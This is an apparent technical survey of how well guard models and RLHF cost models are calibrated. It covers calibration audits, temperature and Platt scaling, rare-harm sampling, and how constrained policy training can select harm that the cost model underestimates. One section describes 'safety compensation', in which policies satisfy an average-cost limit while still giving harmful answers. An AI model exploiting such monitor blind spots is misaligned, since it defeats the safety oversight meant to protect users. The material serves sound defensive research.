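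The six main models are open-weight language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, far weaker than the frontier systems of 2026. Each model chose A to flag an item or B to let it pass. Hu calculated confidence as the probability of the chosen letter divided by the combined probability of both letters, then grouped these values into ten bins.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | ECE on harmful items | ECE on benign items | Log loss |
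|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 2.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 | 1.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 | 1.53 |

Hu found all six models overconfident. The largest was left out of the ranking because it ran at mixed numerical precision. ECE for the other five ranges from 0.127 to 0.368.

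Llama's figures show that a low ECE on one class doesn't necessarily mean a model is well calibrated. Llama flags nearly everything, so it is nearly always right on harmful items, which helps explain its ECE of 0.030 on them. A program that flagged every item with 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0 on harmful items and 1 on benign ones. Llama was right on 15% of the benign items. If it was overconfident in every bin there, its average confidence was about 88%.

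OLMo has the lowest ECE of the ranked models but misses 54% of the harmful items. A weak model can be well calibrated if its confidence is suitably low, but OLMo's ECE is also low because Hu pooled the items from all seven benchmarks. Hu did this because ECE tends to come out too high on small samples. For the other five models, the pooled ECE is within 0.005 of the average over separate benchmarks. For OLMo, the average is 0.172, which is no better than Gemma's 0.171. On BeaverTails alone, OLMo's ECE is 0.446 and it misses 94% of the harmful responses. Pooling probably let its overconfidence on some benchmarks offset its underconfidence on others within the same bins.

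Predicting 50% for every item gives a log loss of $\log 2\approx0.69$, assuming the natural logarithm that is standard for this measure. All six models had higher losses than that because they made mistakes with extreme confidence. Qwen2.5-32B made the right decision on 86% of the items, so its outputs contain useful information, but its probabilities, taken literally, still scored worse than a constant 50%.

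Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. These ratings were better calibrated than the letter probabilities for every model, with an ECE between 0.040 and 0.189. They were worse at ranking decisions by likelihood of error, perhaps because a ten-point scale is coarse.

All of these results depend on the prompt as well as the model. When Hu swapped the letters labeling the two options, Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. OLMo went from missing 80% of the immoral actions in the Ethics benchmark to wrongly flagging 73% of the acceptable ones. Rewording the instructions had smaller effects and reversed the direction of error in only one of twelve cases.

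The benchmark labels have problems too. Hu had two language models relabel 150 items and measured each model's agreement with the original labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on the 25 items from Aegis, where the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. Some of a classifier's apparent miscalibration on Aegis may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as unsafe.

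### Dedicated guards

Like cost models, guard models are trained on safety labels, so their calibration is more relevant here. Hu tested four guard models on the same items but left out Ethics because guard models aren't meant to judge moral actions.

| Guard | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 0.076 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 0.092 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 0.155 |
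| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 0.178 |
| Average of the six general-purpose models | 33% | 18% | 0.205 |

All four guards are better calibrated than the average general-purpose model. The two best, Aegis and WildGuard, had an advantage because their training data overlap with the benchmarks that share their names. On benchmarks without known overlap, the guards' average ECE is 0.13. ShieldGemma's misses are at least partly due to its policy, which covers four types of harm, while BeaverTails labels fourteen.

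Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from each guard's confidence in its chosen label, using 15 bins. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for classifying prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for classifying responses, at 11.4%. The highest averages were 28.5% for prompts and 28.0% for responses. Most guards were overconfident, and several made the majority of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. The two Aegis guards and MD-Judge were exceptions.

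WildGuard's first place depends on two of the seven prompt datasets, which contain only unsafe prompts. ECE on these two is class-conditional and favours guards that flag readily, and WildGuard scored 4.4% and 6.3%. On the five datasets that mix safe and unsafe prompts, its average ECE rises to 18.1%, and the permissive version of the Aegis guard has the lowest average, at 15.5%.

Jailbreaks made calibration much worse. On adversarial prompts, the six guards that can classify prompts had an average ECE of 50.8%. The best of them, WildGuard, had an ECE of 34.9%. When all nine guards classified the responses to those prompts, their average ECE was 20.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak changes the wording of the prompt more than that of the response. The response figure is the closer comparison for a cost model that scores responses.

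Liu and colleagues also split these responses by the language model that generated them. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from Qwen and 37.3% on those from Koala, and Llama Guard 2's ranged from 5.8% to 39.4%. Each of the ten groups has only 33 to 69 responses, which is very few for 15 bins. With 33 responses, a perfectly calibrated guard whose predictions were spread evenly over the upper eight bins would show an ECE of about 16% by chance. The largest differences are probably too big to be due to chance, but the ranking of the ten models is unreliable. They attribute the variation to narrow training data, since guards trained on responses from several models did better. This is worrying for constrained training, where the policy that generates the responses keeps changing.

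Newer guards remain miscalibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) compares twelve released guards with its own, LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. LLaDA-Guard scores how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe" and converts the difference between the scores into a probability. It had the lowest average ECE, at 0.088, followed by Llama Guard 3 at 0.095. The largest Qwen3Guard had an average ECE of 0.138, and the smaller Granite Guardian had 0.258.

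However, average ECE is a poor guide to a guard's calibration in any particular use. A different guard had the lowest ECE on each of the seven datasets, with LLaDA-Guard lowest on one. A guard can also have serious faults that its ECE doesn't reflect. Llama Guard 4's average ECE of 0.127 is middling, but its log loss is 1.69, against 0.47 for Llama Guard 3, so it must make some mistakes with extreme confidence.

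Results for the same guard also vary between audits. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 19.8% for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues measured 8.0%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, they measured 33.8% and 20.6% respectively. Llama Guard 3 was also better calibrated in the newer audit, by Lek and colleagues, on every dataset both audits used. Both audits tested the same released models, so the gaps probably come from details such as prompt format, truncation and bin width. A ten-point difference between guards measured in separate papers may therefore not reflect a real difference in calibration.

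Both audits found that guards' scores partly reflect the safety of the prompt when they should reflect the safety of the response. A cost model with this fault would penalize a policy for politely refusing a dangerous request. When Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a blank space, Llama Guard 3 gave an average 63% probability of being safe when the prompt was safe and 16% when it was unsafe. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard's predicted probability of harm was 39 percentage points higher on average with the unsafe prompt. The increase was 29 points for WildGuard and about 1 point for ShieldGemma, which has separate instructions for prompts and responses.

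Training can partly reduce calibration error. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to score paraphrases consistently cut their ECE on BeaverTails by 35% to 40%. The 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of 0.23 after this training.

A different approach is to train a second model to estimate the chance that a guard's decision is correct. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested several such models on datasets outside their training data. The best had an ECE of 0.206, though the models were good at ranking correct decisions above wrong ones.

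Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, are unusual in measuring the ECE of the predicted probability of harm itself. They stopped each response after ten tokens, generated 16 continuations, and used the share that were harmful as the true probability of harm. Across nine combinations of response-writing model and dataset, ECE was between 0.23 and 0.42 for Llama Guard 3, and between 0.14 and 0.27 for Qwen3Guard. The test was hard for both guards because they normally judge finished responses. The target probabilities are imperfect because a judge model, not human raters, decided which continuations were harmful. On a labelled test set, the judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe responses, and errors of this kind inflate the lowest targets.

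### Cost models used in training

No one seems to have published a calibration audit of a cost model used to train a policy. The closest evidence is two examples from Pandit and colleagues, in which the Safe RLHF cost model gave harm probabilities of 0.80 and 0.70 to responses labelled safe. Their own model gave the same responses 0.05 and 0.35. They chose the examples to illustrate a flaw, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. An audit would take fairly little work, since Dai and colleagues released the Safe RLHF cost model and BeaverTails has a public test set.

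Until someone audits the calibration of a cost model directly, the guard audits are only indirect evidence, and they could make cost models look either better or worse calibrated than they are. Many guards do badly on BeaverTails, where ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.42 in Lek and colleagues' tests. Some of that error arises because a guard follows its developer's definition of harm, which differs from the benchmark's. A cost model trained and tested on labels from the same scheme wouldn't have this problem, so it might do much better. On the other hand, the audited guards are classifiers trained without Safe RLHF's ranking term, which can introduce errors of its own, and they didn't have to score the outputs of a policy that was being optimized against them.

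### Rare harms

A constraint that allows 1% harm depends on predictions near 1% being well calibrated, but benchmarks with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items provide little evidence about whether they are. This is partly because of the base-rate shift described earlier, which makes a high score much weaker evidence of harm when harm is rare.

ECE is also insensitive to errors that are small in absolute terms. If a model predicts a 1% chance of harm for a set of responses and 3% of them are harmful, the policy produces three times as many harmful responses as predicted, but the gap is only two percentage points. If every item in a benchmark were like this, the ECE would be 0.02, lower than the average for any guard Lek and colleagues tested.

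The direct way to check a prediction of 1% is to collect many responses with roughly that prediction and have people label them. If the true share is $p$, a 95% confidence interval with a margin of $d$ on either side needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent labels. For $p=0.01$ and $d=0.005$, this comes to 1,521, or about 1,500. Roughly 15 of those responses would be harmful, and all the information about the rate comes from that handful. *Safety-Flag* contains about 1,400 items in total, so it could not supply enough labels even if a model gave every item a prediction of 1%.

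The number grows quickly as the harm becomes rarer:

| Predicted probability of harm | Margin | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | about 140 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | about 15,000 |

Showing that a rate is below some ceiling takes fewer labels than estimating the rate. If 300 independent responses include no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1%, because at a true rate of 1% there would be a 5% chance of finding none. One harmful response among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

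These counts assume that the responses are independent. Responses to the same prompt tend to be harmful or harmless together, so they provide less information than the same number of responses to different prompts. With $m$ responses per prompt and a correlation of $r$ between their labels, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)r$. For ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, a requirement of 1,500 labels rises to 4,200. It is therefore better to label one response to each of many prompts, drawn from the traffic that the policy will face.

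The labels must also be much more accurate than usual. If raters wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless responses, a true rate of 1% looks like 1.5%, an error as large as the whole margin. A second, more careful review of every response marked harmful would remove most of these false alarms, and for 1,500 responses it would cover only about 22. It would not recover harms that the raters missed.

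## What does temperature scaling repair?

Held-out labels that reveal a calibration error can also help correct it without retraining the cost model. Guo and colleagues introduced the most common correction, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, the temperature. This works well when a model is overconfident in both directions, but it can't correct a model that predicts too little or too much harm everywhere, and that error is often more important for a safety constraint.

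### Fitting one temperature

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled items that the cost model did not see in training, and split them into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Record the cost model's logit $z_i$ for each item in the fitting set. The model's weights stay fixed from here on.
3. Find the temperature $T>0$ that minimizes the log loss of the predictions $\sigma(z_i/T)$ against the labels.
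4. Divide all later logits by $T$, and measure calibration on the test set.

A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. If training has doubled every logit, dividing by $T=2$ restores the correct logits. Dividing by a positive number does not change the order or signs of the logits, so the ranking of items and the decisions at a 50% cut-off stay the same. Decisions at any other fixed cut-off can change. For example, a system that blocks everything above 10% will block many more responses after scaling with $T=3$.

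With $h_i=1$ for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, the best temperature satisfies

$$\sum_i \big(\sigma(z_i/T)-h_i\big)\,z_i=0 .$$

The prediction errors sum to zero when each is multiplied by its logit, but the unweighted errors need not. The average predicted probability can therefore differ from the share of harmful items, even on the fitting set.

### Offsets and step functions

Platt scaling adds an offset. It fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and predicts $\sigma(az+b)$. Temperature scaling is the special case with $a=1/T$ and $b=0$, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Minimizing the log loss over $b$ as well gives a further condition:

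$$\sum_i \big(\sigma(az_i+b)-h_i\big)=0 .$$

Fitting an offset makes the average prediction equal the share of harmful items in the fitting set. An offset can also undo a class weight exactly, which no temperature can do.

Some distortions, such as the one caused by mislabelled items, are not linear in the logits. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves order, even a nonlinear one, if the labels used to fit it are clean. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) defines it as finding the non-decreasing step function $f$ that minimizes $\sum_i (f(p_i)-h_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the uncorrected probability. However, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) warns that it overfits more easily.

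The invented model from the first section shows the difference. It underpredicts harm in all three groups. The corrected columns assume a fitting set with harmful shares exactly equal to the true ones:

| Group | True share harmful | Original | Temperature ($T=1.48$) | Platt ($a=0.94$, $b=1.21$) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 ordinary answers | 2% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2% |
| 150 pieces of borderline advice | 20% | 5% | 12% | 17% | 20% |
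| 50 sets of explicit instructions | 80% | 60% | 57% | 83% | 80% |
| Average | 8.6% | 4.15% | 6.8% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

Temperature scaling helps with the first two groups but makes the third worse, because it pulls the predicted 60% towards 50% when the true share is higher. A policy with these responses would still pass a 7% limit. Platt scaling gets the average right, but it also moves the 50% cut-off, so any response with an original probability above about 22% now counts as harmful.

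Isotonic regression looks perfect here because each group has a single score and the fitting set has no sampling noise. With real data, it is least reliable at the low end. If none of the 300 lowest-scoring items in the fitting set are harmful, it assigns each a probability of harm of exactly 0%, although the true rate could still be 1%.

Contextual calibration needs no labels. The engineer gives the guard model an input without content, such as a single space, and records its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". The method divides each later probability by the recorded one for the same label, then rescales the two results to sum to 1. This is equivalent to subtracting a fixed offset from every later logit. The offset is the logit of the empty input, on the assumption that an empty input should score 50%. Batch calibration instead estimates the offset from the average prediction on a batch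 of unlabelled items.

| Method | What it can change | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Scale of the logits | Labelled items |
| Platt scaling | Scale and offset | Labelled items, including enough harmful ones to fix the offset |
| Isotonic regression | Any order-preserving distortion | Many labelled items across the whole range of scores |
| Contextual calibration | Offset | An input without content |
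| Batch calibration | Offset | Unlabelled items from the data in use |

Neither label-free offset works well when harms are rare. If a correct model predicts 4% harm on average, batch calibration treats the low average as bias and adds 3.2 to every logit. The prediction for a response with a 1% probability of harm then rises to about 20%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls temperature scaling the most effective of these corrections, citing Guo and colleagues' finding that it matched or beat isotonic regression and other complex methods on many datasets. But the ranking depends on the task and the measure. *When to Act* (2026) compared three methods on a model that predicts a person's next action for an assistive robot. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling (0.071 against 0.085), but Platt scaling had a lower log loss (2.06 against 2.22) and a lower Brier score.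 Isotonic regression had the lowest ECE (0.039), although it corrected only the confidence in the top prediction.

Good average calibration also doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. *ConformalGuard* (2026) notes that neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression controls the false-alarm rate at a chosen threshold, and that the fitted temperature can overfit the validation data.

### Correction experiments

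Hu fitted one temperature for each general-purpose model in the Safety-Flag audit. He used half of the pooled items to fit it and the other half to measure ECE, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
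| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

Temperature scaling fits only a single number, yet it cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The temperatures also show how extreme the original confidence was. With $T=9$, a logit of 9 becomes a logit of 1, which lowers the predicted probability from 99.99% to 73%.

Temperature scaling didn't change the models' decisions or their ordering by confidence, which is mathematically guaranteed. Hu also tested what happens when a person reviews the half of the items on which a model is least confident. On the remaining half, Gemma's error rate was 8.4%, down from 17.3% on all items, but OLMo's was still 24.7%, down from 32.2%. Temperature scaling can't improve these figures, because it leaves the same items in each half.

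Temperature scaling also can't stop Llama from flagging nearly everything, because every item that Llama flags keeps a probability of harm above 50% at any temperature. If 1% of the items in use were harmful and Llama flagged benign ones at its benchmark rate of 85%, its average predicted probability of harm would still be at least 42% after scaling. Retraining can lower the false-alarm rate, which was 17% for a version of Llama trained to reason before answering.

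These conditions favoured temperature scaling because the fitting and test halves came from the same mixture of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues tested a harder case by fitting each guard model's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and using it on all their other datasets. For response classification, average ECE fell by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points for eight of the nine guards, but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge. MD-Judge was one of the few guards that weren't overconfident, so a temperature suited to XSTest probably made it underconfident elsewhere. For prompt classification, average ECE barely changed for most guards, even though those averages include XSTest itself.

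Fitting on similar data worked better. Liu and colleagues took 100 items from the training set of WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and measured ECE on its test set:

| Guard and task | No correction | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
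| Llama Guard, responses | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

For two of the three guards, the XSTest temperature made response classification less well calibrated than no correction. Even with the better temperature, the calibration errors are large, and one-sided mistakes help explain them. On the WildGuardMix prompts, the first Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. Given the dataset's mix of labels, those rates mean that its "unsafe" verdicts were right about 93% of the time and its "safe" verdicts about 67%. Overconfidence in "safe" therefore needs a much stronger correction than overconfidence in "unsafe", but a single temperature applies the same scaling to both. Platt scaling adds an offset, which might have helped, but the study did not test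 it.

They did test contextual calibration, and concluded that it works well for prompts. It lowered average ECE for five of the six guards that classify prompts. But any shift towards "unsafe" lowers ECE on the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, and contextual calibration improved the average on the five mixed datasets for only two guards. WildGuard gives an empty prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method adds 5.3 to its logit for "unsafe" on every prompt. As a result, its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on a dataset of harmful prompts but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Contextual calibration helped two of nine guards on responses, which are what a cost model scores.

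Training can sometimes replace temperature scaling. *Guarding the Meaning* reports that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of its base guard models, and that its paraphrase training gave comparable or better calibration without scaling.

### Limits on the average probability

Temperature scaling preserves the order of all responses, but it can still change whether a policy satisfies a safety constraint. Suppose the constraint limits the average predicted probability of harm to 5%. A policy whose responses all score 1% passes. After scaling with $T=3$, the same responses score 18%, and the policy fails.

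| Original probability | With $T=3$ | With $T=9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 18% | 38% |
| 5% | 27% | 42% |
| 90% | 68% | 56% |

With $T=9$, the temperature fitted for Llama, a response needs an original logit below about −26 to score under 5%.

Temperature scaling can also reverse which of two policies looks safer. Suppose one policy's responses all score 3%, while another's score 0.1% in 96% of cases and 95% in the rest. The first has the lower average, at 3% against 3.9%. With $T=3$ the averages become 24% and 12%, so the second looks safer. This happens because temperature scaling changes the gaps between scores, even though it preserves the order of individual responses.

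Safety benchmarks often contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones, and a temperature fitted on them is right only for that mix. If it were also right for the data in use, the higher numbers would be correct and the policy should fail. If harm instead occurs in 1% of responses in use, the base-rate correction subtracts 4.6 from each scaled logit. The response that originally scored 1% has a scaled logit of −1.5, which becomes −6.1, or about 0.2%. With scaling alone, the policy would therefore have failed even though it was safer than the original scores indicated.

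Fitting the temperature on data with the right harm rate doesn't remove the need for an offset. A response that scores 50% has a logit of 0, which stays 0 when divided by any temperature. For a 1% harm rate, the base-rate correction must turn a score of 50% on balanced data into 1%, which requires an offset.

The simplest solution is to fit Platt scaling on a representative sample of the policy's own responses. The average calibrated prediction then equals the observed harm rate on that sample, which is the quantity the constraint limits. But when harm is rare and the scale is known, the standard error of the offset is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of harmful responses in the sample. With 15 harmful responses among 1,500, that is 0.26, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.7 times the estimate. With 100 responses and a true rate of 1%, there is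 a 37% chance that none is harmful, and then the log loss keeps falling as the offset goes to minus infinity. The sample may also stop being representative once the policy starts training against the cost model.

### Limits on the average logit

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, which is an average logit. Dividing every logit by $T$ divides the average by $T$ too, so for a limit of zero

$$\mathbb{E}[z/T]\le 0\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathbb{E}[z]\le 0 .$$

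Temperature scaling never changes which policies pass. It does shrink the cost signal, so the multiplier $\lambda$ has to be $T$ times larger to have the same effect, which can change training speed.

Temperature scaling leaves the constraint on average cost unchanged only when the limit is zero. Dai and colleagues later used a limit of −3, and the average of $z/T$ meets it only if the average of $z$ is at most $-3T$. With $T=3$, the original costs would have to average −9 or less. Platt scaling replaces $z$ with $az+b$, and the offset $b$ changes the constraint under either limit. With a limit of zero, the original costs would have to average at most $-b/a$.

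The average logit is a poor measure of harm, even though it is insensitive to temperature. Suppose 90% of a policy's responses have a cost of −10 and the other 10% have a cost of +5. The average is −8.5, which meets both limits. But a cost of +5 means a 99.3% probability of harm, so the cost model predicts that a tenth of the responses are harmful. The policy would still meet a limit of zero if two-thirds of its responses had a cost of +5, or a limit of −3 if about 47% did. A limit on the average probability would reject the original policy, whose average is 9.9%.

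Logits have no lower bound, so a policy can meet the limit by making safe answers even more cautious while leaving dangerous ones unchanged. Lowering a response's cost from −10 to −20 reduces its predicted probability of harm by less than 0.005 percentage points, yet it offsets two responses with a cost of +5 each.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They demonstrated it with a language model whose average cost was below the limit, although nearly half of its responses had positive costs. Further training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, because the constraint was already satisfied.

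### Rectified Policy Optimization

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) counts only positive costs, so a very safe answer can't offset a harmful one. Peng and colleagues require $C(x,y)\le 0$ for every response and rewrite this as a penalty on the average of $\max\{C,0\}$. A safe answer adds zero to that average instead of a negative number, so the average is zero only when practically no response has a positive cost.

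In each training step, RePO samples a batch of responses. It trains on reward alone for responses whose cost $C$ is at or below zero, and on reward minus $\lambda C$ for the rest. It then raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch average of $\max\{C,0\}$, up to a fixed ceiling. Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, this $\lambda$ never decreases.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method that trains directly on preference data for helpfulness and safety in turn. They used two starting models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, and the released Safe RLHF reward and cost models:

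| Starting model and method | Average cost | Responses with cost at or below 0 | Responses GPT-4 judged safe | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama, no safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
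| Llama, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| Llama, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF policies show compensation on real prompts. The Llama version's average cost of −6.92 is far below zero, yet 23% of its responses have positive costs. RePO lowered that share to under 9% without reducing reward. The first two columns come from the same cost model used for training, so GPT-4's judgments are more independent evidence, and they favour RePO for both starting models. GPT-4's safety rates are much lower than the cost model's, but the two evaluations mostly used different prompts, so the gap isn't a direct measure of miscalibration.

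Temperature scaling doesn't change which responses RePO penalizes, since dividing a cost by $T$ doesn't change its sign. But if an error in the zero point makes every cost 1 too low, RePO won't penalize responses with a true probability of harm of up to 73%. Even with perfect calibration, a response with a 45% probability of harm has a cost of −0.2 and counts as safe, so a policy that produced only such responses would satisfy the constraint. Moving the cut-off from 0 to −3 would limit each response to a predicted probability of harm of about 5%.

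Pandit and colleagues argue that enforcing a cost limit on every possible response is brittle because training then depends on the single worst violation. Their method averages the cost across responses and applies a penalty only if the average exceeds the limit. This avoids penalizing a policy that already meets the limit, but safe responses can still offset harmful ones in the average. The objection applies more to RePO's stated constraint than to its algorithm, which averages the positive costs over a batch and caps $\lambda$.

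### Logits as a training signal

Limiting the average probability would also prevent compensation, but replacing costs with probabilities throughout would create a problem because probabilities saturate. The slope of the logistic function is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a logit of 0 but only 0.0066 at +5 or −5.

A policy learns from differences between the responses it samples. Suppose it samples two dangerous answers with costs, in logits, of 8 and 5. Their predicted probabilities of harm are 99.97% and 99.3%, so a penalty on probability barely distinguishes them and gives the policy little indication of how to improve. A penalty on logits separates them by 3. This difference matters most early in training, when many responses are clearly harmful.

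At the safe end, saturation is useful. Lowering a cost from −5 to −10 reduces the probability of harm by only 0.7 percentage points, while lowering it from +5 to 0 reduces it by 49 points. An average of logits counts both changes equally. RePO's penalty excludes the first change and counts the second in full. The function $\log(1+e^{C})$ does nearly the same without a sharp corner at zero, and it equals the cost model's log loss if the response were labeled harmless.

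The policy and the multiplier can use different measures. An engineer could train the policy on logits or their positive parts, and adjust $\lambda$ by comparing the average calibrated probability with the harm limit. Du and colleagues propose a similar separation. With different measures, the two updates no longer solve a single Lagrangian problem, so the standard convergence results don't apply directly. But $\lambda$ would rise whenever the predicted harm rate exceeded the limit, however cautious the policy's safest answers were.

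## What does policy optimization do to calibration?

A correction fitted on the reference policy's responses holds only for that policy's mix of responses. Training changes how often the policy gives each response, and this policy-induced shift can make the average prediction differ from the true harm rate even if the cost model and the raters stay the same. An exact formula gives the size of the resulting error.

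### The covariance formula

Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy and $\pi$ the policy after training. For prompt $x$ and response $y$, let $p(x,y)$ be the true probability of harm and $q(x,y)=\sigma(C(x,y))$ the prediction. The residual $e=p-q$ is positive where the cost model underestimates harm. The density ratio

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

is 8 for a response that the new policy gives eight times as often as the reference policy did. Both policies receive the same mix of prompts.

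An average over the new policy's responses equals an average over the reference policy's responses weighted by $w$. The error in the estimated harm rate is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[p]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,e]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w,e)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e].$$

The average of $w$ is 1, because the new policy's probabilities sum to 1. The average of $e$ is 0 if the cost model is calibrated on the reference policy. The last product is then zero, which leaves

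$$\text{true harm rate}-\text{estimated harm rate}=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w,e).$$

The cost model underestimates the new policy's harm if training makes high-residual responses more frequent. The formula requires that the reference policy could have produced every response the new policy gives. For any other response, the ratio is undefined, and calibration on the reference policy implies nothing about it.

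Suppose the cost model gives every response a 5% probability of harm, but the responses are of two kinds:

| Kind | Share under reference policy | Share under new policy | Density ratio | True probability of harm | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 20% | 0.22 | 2% | −3 points |
| Second | 10% | 80% | 8 | 32% | +27 points |

Under the reference policy, the true harm rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. The model predicts 5%, so it is perfectly calibrated. Under the new policy, the true rate rises to 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 32% = 26%, but the model still predicts 5%. The covariance is 0.9 × 0.22 × (−3) + 0.1 × 8 × 27 = 21 points, which equals the gap between the true and predicted rates. With a limit of 5%, the multiplier $\lambda$ would not rise, because the predicted rate does not exceed the limit.

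Temperature scaling can't fix this, because both kinds of response have the same logit, −2.94, and dividing it by any temperature gives both the same result. Platt scaling and isotonic regression also map equal logits to equal probabilities. If they were fitted on the new policy's responses, they would give 26% to both kinds, which is right on average for that policy but wrong for each kind.

### How training selects underestimated harm

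Some shifts do no damage. If the model is fully calibrated, the residual averages zero among responses with the same score, so the covariance comes entirely from shifts between responses that share a score:

$$\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w,e)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w,e\mid q)\big].$$

If training makes high-scoring responses rarer and low-scoring ones more common, and treats responses with equal scores alike, most of the remaining harm will come from responses the cost model scored low. The average prediction will still match the actual rate of harm, because about one in a hundred responses with a calibrated score of 1% is harmful. But a policy chooses among responses to one prompt at a time, so this result requires calibration within each prompt, which a pooled test can't establish.

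Constrained training also pursues reward, and reward can separate responses that the cost model scores alike. Training usually includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log w$ over the new policy's responses, which measures in units called nats how far the policy has moved. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that maximizes reward $r$ minus $\lambda$ times cost is

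$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Among responses to the same prompt with the same cost, $w$ is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so training favours responses with higher reward. If these are also more harmful than their cost scores imply, the cost model underestimates the trained policy's harm. This is plausible when the reward measures helpfulness. Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with a question about how to become a serial killer, where the more complete answer counts as more helpful and the refusal as less harmful.

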